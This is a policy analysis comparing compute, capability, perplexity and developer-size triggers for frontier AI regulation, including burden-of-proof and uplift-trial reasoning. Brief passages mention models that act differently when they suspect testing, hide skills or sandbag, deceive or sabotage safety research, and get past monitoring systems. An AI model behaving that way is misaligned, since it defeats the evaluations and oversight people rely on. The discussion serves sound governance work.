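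California's threshold is more rigid in both directions. A developer cannot escape the law by showing that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is harmless, and the state cannot extend the law to a model that looks dangerous but was trained with less compute. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the technology department. This gave developers certainty, but changing the threshold now requires a new law. New York also uses 10^26 FLOP. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both states' laws with Illinois's frontier AI law.

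As companies spend more on training, a fixed compute threshold covers more models, including unremarkable ones. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 for this reason. But as companies learn to train more efficiently, a fixed threshold also misses a growing number of capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25. Both recommendations can be reasonable, because an old threshold can cover too many weak models and too few strong ones at the same time.

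### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Companies can calculate compute before they train a model, and outsiders can in principle check it. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because it covers only developers who can afford very large training runs, and they can afford to comply.

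Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as a way to determine which safeguards a model needs. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 5 are dangerous, and 20 exceed the compute threshold, including 4 of the dangerous ones. Regulators can find those 4 by testing 20 models instead of 1,000. The other 16 are false alarms, and their developers spend a few weeks on testing. The serious error is that nobody examines the fifth dangerous model, which falls below the threshold.

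Regulators could check compute figures, but the methods for doing so are undeveloped. Ansari finds that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on figures that companies reported themselves. Cloud providers already record chip hours, power use and network traffic for billing, and software can use such signals to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy under cooperative conditions. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against companies that disguise their training, and its accuracy falls if a company splits the work among several providers. Even so, a regulator has more evidence for checking a compute figure than for determining why an employer laid off its staff.

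### Hooker's objection, and what has happened since

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out the year before and has more than 20 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula above and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

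Later events have mostly supported this objection. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less compute than the threshold. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The recommendation is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most competitors and so might be affected more than they would by a lower line.

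backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figures include training after the initial stage, so Anthropic did not get below the line by leaving part of the work out. A commenter on the same post notes that "most" models still allows the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, to be above it. One model above the line is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to models that are themselves above the line, so the company could release a highly capable model below it without one.

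Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers, further weakens the link between compute and capability. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its large R1 model, to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, which then beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. If such a run used 10 billion tokens, the formula gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.002% of California's threshold. The run would take about 1,300 chip hours and cost roughly $4,000 at $3 an hour. California also counts the small model's original training, but that may be far below the threshold too. The statute doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model.

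New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. A $4,000 run would fall far below that threshold unless the state added the cost of the original training.

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), gives the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold accounts for computation at run time. By Ansari's estimate, a skill that requires 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one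 pass might require only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer.

Adding run-time computation to the total would create a different problem, because the total would then mostly measure how popular a model is. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens uses 2 × 10^15 operations. At a billion such answers a day, it would reach 10^26 in 50 days. A harmless homework helper could therefore pass the threshold, while a model that one group ran on its own computers to plan an attack would stay below it.

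### Disputes about what counts

The definition of training compute is more open to dispute than the formula suggests. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a final training run, 1 × 10^25 on failed runs that it had to restart, and 2 × 10^25 on generating training data with another model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. Excluding the failed runs would bring the total down to the threshold, and excluding the data generation would bring it below. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to differ on what to count, so that two laws with the same threshold could cover different models.

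The later stages of training also now use a larger share of the compute, so a definition that left them out would miss a growing part of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the initial stage once took about 99% of the compute, but that by 2025 observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%.

The hardest case for compute thresholds raises the counterfactual problem again. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. If the law covers the new model because a covered model made it possible, someone has to decide how much of the discovery was due to the AI and how much to the researchers. Legislators chose compute partly to avoid such questions.

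### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids these accounting disputes. The regulator picks a test, such as finding vulnerabilities in software, and sets a pass mark. The same mark applies even if the developer used distillation or a better algorithm, and if the test allows the model time to reason, the score also reflects computation at run time.

The drawback of capability thresholds is that a developer cannot reliably predict a test score before training, whereas it can calculate its compute in advance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out why. One reason is that a score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to both the right answer and the few wrong answers on offer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers change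 less predictably as models grow. A company may therefore not learn that a capability threshold applies until it has trained the model, which is too late for duties such as securing the training run.

Tests also become obsolete, and Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks already have. The formula behind the capability index that METR used at Anthropic shows why. With *a* set to 1, two more units of capability can raise a model's score from 50% to 88%, but if the model is already four units above the benchmark's difficulty, they raise it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. On a 200-question test, a large improvement would show up as about three more right answers, which a few errors in the answer key could hide. A law that names a benchmark will need a new one within a few years, and companies will then disagree about which score on the new test is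 equivalent to the old pass mark.

A low score may also mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose a model breaks into a computer in 10% of its attempts. Given 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the threshold is a 50% chance of success, the model crosses it with seven attempts but not with six. Better instructions, software tools and further training can raise scores too. A test therefore shows the minimum a model can do, and a developer that would rather stay below a threshold has little reason to test more thoroughly.

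If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, its score is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects future models to recognize more often that they are being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Finally, benchmark scores don't measure how much a model helps people in practice. The models that did so well on biology benchmarks in 2025 had no clear effect on what novices achieved in the laboratory. A capability threshold could therefore impose strict safeguards on a model that gives attackers little practical help. It could also miss a model whose answers are no better than a rival's but whose explanations are easier for beginners to follow. Detecting either error requires comparing how people perform with and without the model.

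### Perplexity as a limit

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated a measure that falls between compute and test scores. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. For each token, the calculation takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

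log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

If the model always gives the right token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss" and measure it after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. None would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expected transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-4o, from 2024, was at about 0.90.

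In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity in OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one. If better algorithms caused such an acceleration, a compute threshold could miss much of it, because they let a model reach a lower perplexity with the same compute.

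Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this argument, with capability scores from Anthropic's index.

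| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

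The history supports Kaplan on this point. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. The limit would have been more informative in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again. That reversal also complicates the case made by earlier critics of compute thresholds, such as Caputo (2025), whose *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Any trigger based on one stage of training is useful only while that stage remains important.

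Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. One splits the passage into 120 tokens, for an average loss of 1.0 per token, and the other splits it into 180, for an average of 0.67. A rule that stopped models with an average below 0.7 would stop only the second. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data.

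Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game a limit on perplexity. In their extreme example, a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need access to the training methods and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think an imperfect limit would slow progress and companies could improve it later.

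Faisal describes Kaplan's alternative as having three parts: a capability score taken after all training, checks on whether a model can get past the systems that watch it for unsafe behavior, and an estimate of how much AI contributes to the pace of AI research. The third is counterfactual, and adopting it across the industry would mean repeating METR's assessment at every leading company, with the same uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

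### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the trigger should depend on the company rather than the model. A law could cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or on computing exceeds a set amount. They estimate that five to ten companies in the United States build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

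Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI and trains ten models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. California's compute threshold would cover none of them, but a spending threshold of $1 billion would cover the company and everything it builds, including models it never releases. The spending threshold would also suit duties that don't concern any particular model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by insiders. It would still work if the next advance came from a technique that needs little training compute.

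SB 53 already bases its heavier duties on company size, measured by revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. They later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a poor substitute for spending because a lab with billions from investors but nothing yet on sale would escape those duties.

Any size threshold would miss small groups, which can be dangerous too. A five-person company that spent $4,000 on removing the safeguards from an open-weight model would fall far below any plausible threshold. Companies might also keep their spending just under the threshold, as French firms do with their headcount, or move work to contractors. Accountants would have to separate AI research from other software development, a distinction that companies and tax examiners have long disputed under the research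 tax credit.

### The three kinds side by side

The table compares the three kinds of trigger, with developer size added.

| | Compute | Capability | Counterfactual | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer is available | Before training | After at least some training | Usually after release or harm | Every year, before any new model |
| Who can verify it | The developer, and cloud providers in part | Anyone with enough access to the model | Few people without the company's private evidence | Auditors, from the accounts |
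| How closely it tracks harm | Loosely, and less so since 2024 | Fairly closely, but scores can mislead | Most closely in principle, but estimates are imprecise | Loosely |
| How companies can avoid it | Efficient training, distillation, more computation at run time | Weak testing, training a model to hide skills | Choosing the baseline, misreporting causes | Staying just under the limit, using contractors |
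| Cost of measuring | Almost nothing | Low per model once a test exists | High, such as $1.9 million for one laboratory trial | Low |
| Legal certainty | High once the law defines training | Moderate, until the test wears out | Low | High once the law defines spending |

Compute thresholds are best for deciding early, and with little effort, which models to examine more closely. Capability tests are best for deciding which safeguards a particular model needs before release, and developer size is best for duties that concern the whole company, such as security. Counterfactual triggers are best for deciding who should pay for a harm or a lost job, because FLOP counts and test scores don't measure whether the AI made any difference.

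## Who has to prove the effect, and how triggers can be combined

When the evidence doesn't show whether a model exceeds a limit, whether the rule applies depends on who has the burden of proof. The largest laboratory trial estimated the uplift from mid-2025 models at about 1.4-fold, with an uncertainty range that included both no effect and a doubling. Suppose a rule required safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' success. It would cover these models if the developer had to disprove the doubling, but not if a regulator had to prove it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each faced this kind of doubt about a new model, and both applied the stricter safeguards.

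### The same evidence, opposite results

Hong and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for this uplift. Most of that interval lies below 2 but some lies above it, so a regulator could not prove a doubling and a developer could not disprove one.

The standard of proof also matters. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, there is about a 13% chance that the true uplift exceeds 2.

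| Who has to prove what | Standard: more likely than not | Standard: 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator: uplift is above 2 | 13% likely, so no safeguards | 13% likely, so no safeguards |
| Developer: uplift is below 2 | 87% likely, so no safeguards | 87% likely, so safeguards apply |

Under the looser standard, it doesn't matter who has the burden of proof, because the evidence clearly favors one side. The burden decides the result only when neither side can meet the standard.

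The burden of proof also affects which trials companies pay for. A small trial that finds no effect suits the developer if the regulator has to prove the effect. If the developer has to disprove it, the same trial leaves the safeguards in place, so the developer has a reason to fund a larger one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. They also want researchers who find no significant effect to use an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

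The number of participants needed depends on the limit. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, detecting a fivefold increase with 95% power takes about 53 people per group, while detecting a doubling takes about 530. The laboratory trial had groups of 76 and 77, and the whole interval for its estimated effect lies below a fivefold increase, so a developer that had to rule out an increase of that size could have relied on the trial as it was run.

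### Weighing the cost of a mistake

A regulator can also act without proof either way, by comparing expected costs. The rule is to apply a safeguard if

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the model has a serious effect, B is the harm the safeguard would avoid if it does, and C is the cost of the safeguard.

Forecasters surveyed about the laboratory trial expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a major outbreak in 2028. Suppose a doubling would add 0.1 points a year, an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, and the safeguard would prevent half of the added risk. If the model does double success, the safeguard avoids an expected $500 million of harm a year. With p at 13%, the expected benefit falls to $65 million a year. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, the developer should apply it, even though the model probably does not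 double novices' success.

The safeguard is worthwhile whenever p exceeds C/B, which here is 10%, far below the 50% that a civil court would require.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Hong and colleagues also estimated an uplift of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. On that estimate, the chance of a doubling is about 7.4% and the safeguard is worth $37 million, less than it costs. But a regulator who put the cost of an outbreak at $10 trillion would apply the safeguard if the chance of a doubling were above 1%. The size of the harm, which no trial measures, can matter more than the uplift.

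By the same numbers, a trial that settled the question would have an 87% chance of letting the developer drop a safeguard that costs $50 million a year, an expected saving of about $43 million for each year the result stayed relevant. Another reason to apply the safeguard first is that the developer can remove it later if the evidence shows it isn't needed, but nobody can undo an outbreak.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI acted on doubt

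In 2025, Anthropic's scaling policy put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic had to apply stricter protections to any model that had reached a threshold or that it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. The threshold for ASL-3, its third level of protections, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or use weapons of mass destruction.

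Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold, but expected later models to come close. It therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the model had been shown to need it, which gave the company time to improve the protections before they became essential. When Claude Opus 4 was ready in May 2025, it performed clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it activated them. It did not do the same for Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less.

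The protections included classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also required two people to authorize access to the model's weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems. It said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold. OpenAI believed that several recent improvements could together take a model over it even if each might look minor, a cumulative effect that a rolling baseline would have missed.

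The evidence was mixed. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but it also gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced user's work. A separate group of experts found that the model gave no significant help with designing new weapons. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections.

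OpenAI extended this reasoning to hacking in February 2026, with a clearer rule for when doubt should count. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: finding and using software flaws, attacking a simulated network from start to finish, and succeeding consistently. OpenAI treats a model that passes all three as High because it can no longer rule out that the model has reached that level. Passing does not prove that it has, since the tests are easier than attacks on well-defended systems. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

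This rule makes the decision more predictable, but small differences can still decide it. OpenAI had found the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High. On the consistency test, the two models scored 87% and 90%, a difference of about three attempts in 102.

### Objections to acting on doubt

Classifiers sometimes block harmless questions from legitimate users, such as students and researchers, and they use extra computing power. In response, Anthropic in 2025 blocked only a narrow range of content and exempted customers it had vetted. By February 2026, it reported that it had run the protections at reasonable cost. That is good evidence that these safeguards are practical, but it doesn't show that more demanding ones would be. Anthropic cites a RAND report finding that the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable governments, is "currently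 not possible." If developers had to meet that level whenever a model's risk was in doubt, they might not be able to release the model at all.

A second objection is that companies may never find enough evidence to stop. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests can't show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials finish too late to settle the question. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5 as about ChatGPT agent, and it also gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High label in biology. If every new model gets the label, people can no longer use it to tell models apart.

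The reply is that safeguards can be useful even if the label isn't. Models have become more capable since 2025, so one that newly qualified then would probably still qualify now. In *Risky Business*, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised OpenAI's early classification as an example for other developers. But a provisional precaution can easily become permanent. Anthropic's current policy commits it to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, but not to revisiting whether its models need them.

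Precaution can also make a threshold less useful as a warning. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, and its own uncertainty was a weak reason to ask others to bear the burden. A company can justify its own safeguards by saying that it cannot rule out a danger, but a legislature usually wants stronger evidence before it requires them of everyone.

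Companies may also redefine what a threshold requires as they approach it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It then activated the third without publicly defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised that system in October 2024. The revision may have been sensible, since safeguards for distant models are hard to specify, but outsiders could no longer use the original promise to predict what Anthropic would do.

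Publishing the probability as well as the label would answer part of this criticism. Readers would learn much more from "High, because we estimate a 13% chance that the model doubles novices' success" than from "High, as a precaution", and they could see whether the next model differed.

### Putting the triggers in order

A law can require expensive evidence only for the few models that need it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their Institute for Law & AI comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommend using compute as an initial filter and adding capability tests. A law could then use uplift trials and liability, with a different burden of proof at each stage.

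| Stage | Evidence | Who has to show what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Training compute or the developer's spending | Developer reports the figures | Model must take the tests |
| Capability tests | Scores compared with set pass marks | Developer shows that the model falls clearly short | Provisional safeguards if it can't |
| Uplift evidence | Trials of people with and without the model | Developer to loosen safeguards, regulator to tighten them | Stronger or weaker safeguards |
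| Liability | Logs and records of a particular harm | Injured person, helped by any legal presumptions | Compensation |

In the earlier example, a compute threshold picked out 20 of 1,000 models, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. If the filter also covers every model from developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI, it might add 30 more, including the fifth dangerous one. Tests then flag 10 of these 50 models, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. The 10 get provisional safeguards immediately, and researchers run one large trial on several of them with a shared control group.

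At the third stage, the developer could loosen the safeguards if the whole interval for uplift lay below the limit, and the regulator could tighten them if the whole interval lay above it. Otherwise the safeguards would stay as they were. With a limit of 2, the models of mid-2025 would have kept their provisional safeguards. The safeguards could also become stricter gradually as the estimate rose, much as Casar's bill ties tax rates to unemployment, so that an estimate just above 2 would not bring much stricter safeguards than one just below it.

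Misses add up across the stages. If the filter catches 80% of dangerous models and the tests catch 90% of those, 28% go undetected. A filter triggered by either compute or spending misses fewer dangerous models but requires more testing. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful with the models that no earlier stage caught. Courts could also presume causation against a developer that skipped a required test, much as Europe's new product liability rules presume it in some cases.

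Arnold and Bernardo also suggest ways for models to leave the system, such as exempting a model that has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use. This works for common harms such as fraud, where a few months of data can provide a lot of evidence, but it works badly for rare ones. If a model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outbreak, there would be a 99.95% chance of its causing none in six months, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that it was safe.

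### Mandatory review above a set ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that regulators require a review when a model's uplift ratio, which extends relative risk to test scores, exceeds a set value. They don't propose a legal limit, but the choice would matter. The ratios in their table of published studies range from 0.94 to 2.5, so a limit of 5 would have triggered no reviews.

A limit of 2 would have triggered some reviews, but not consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one Anthropic trial, in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and 1.5 in another trial with the same kind of task. Claude Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.5 on the plans but 1.82 on a virus reconstruction task. A developer that could choose the task or the trial could therefore often avoid a review.

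The ratio also depends on how researchers score the task. Suppose people average 20 points without a model and 40 with it, a ratio of 2. If the researchers add an easy step worth 20 points that everyone completes, the averages become 40 and 60 and the ratio falls to 1.5, although the model still adds 20 points.

When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, which deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio may be luck. If 1% of people can do a task and the model makes no difference, a trial with 50 people per group has about a 24% chance of recording no successes in the control group and at least one in the other. A law would need to set a minimum trial size and base the review on the interval instead of the ratio alone.

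To keep up with new releases, Vaccaro and colleagues would predict a model's uplift from its benchmark scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set value. Making these predictions requires data from many past trials. Their table contains only nine numerical ratios, from several different tasks, which is too few to show which benchmarks predict uplift. Still, an unreliable trigger does less damage when it only leads to a review than when it blocks a release.

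### Keeping the limits up to date

Any limit in this sequence will become outdated. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and they note that the final version of California's SB 1047 provided for almost no updating beyond an adjustment for inflation. Its successor, SB 53, requires yearly recommendations, but only the legislature can act on them.

Legislators hesitate to let an agency change the limits because companies might face sudden new duties, the agency might extend the law too far, or its staff might lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo recommend regular reviews on a fixed schedule, with advance notice, a list of the evidence the agency must consider, and enough money for expert advice. They also recommend a purpose clause that limits what updates can cover. One of their examples would confine updates to the most advanced models and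 those that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. The second half of that clause is counterfactual, so a company could challenge an update by disputing the baseline.

A law that uses uplift would require the agency to review the baseline and the tests as well as the limit. As the tools available without AI improve, the agency would need to decide whether to move the baseline, and it would need to replace tests that become too easy. Moving the baseline can have as much effect as changing the limit, so reviews should cover both together. Otherwise, an agency could loosen the rule while leaving the stated limit unchanged.

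Arnold and Bernardo suggest a heavier burden of proof for extending a law to open-weight models, which they consider clearly beneficial on balance so far. Regulators would have to show that these models materially increase marginal risk and that no lighter restriction would be adequate. This burden would protect a useful source of research and competition. But an open-weight release can't be undone, so waiting for proof is riskier than it is with closed models. The expected-cost rule could justify the opposite burden for the most capable open-weight models.

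### What the sequence leaves unsolved

Combining conditions gives companies more to dispute. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an example. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High label in cybersecurity had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI had not met it. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

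OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. It treated the model as dangerous at hacking because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking long-range independence despite being uncertain about that too. The second judgment may well have been right. Still, a law that combines triggers has to assign the burden of proof for each condition separately, or a company can be cautious about one and relaxed about another. Making frameworks legally binding could also discourage precaution, since a company that applies a High label early would take on duties it could otherwise have avoided.

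The sequence also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Without a defined risk tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a 13% chance of a doubling should require safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later. Their criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

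Finally, someone has to judge whether a developer has met its burden. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers "make a strong argument" for the safety of their models. It concludes that third parties should probably judge these arguments, since companies may disagree about what counts as a good one. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision about the company's own models. Outside reviewers can publish their objections but can't stop a release.
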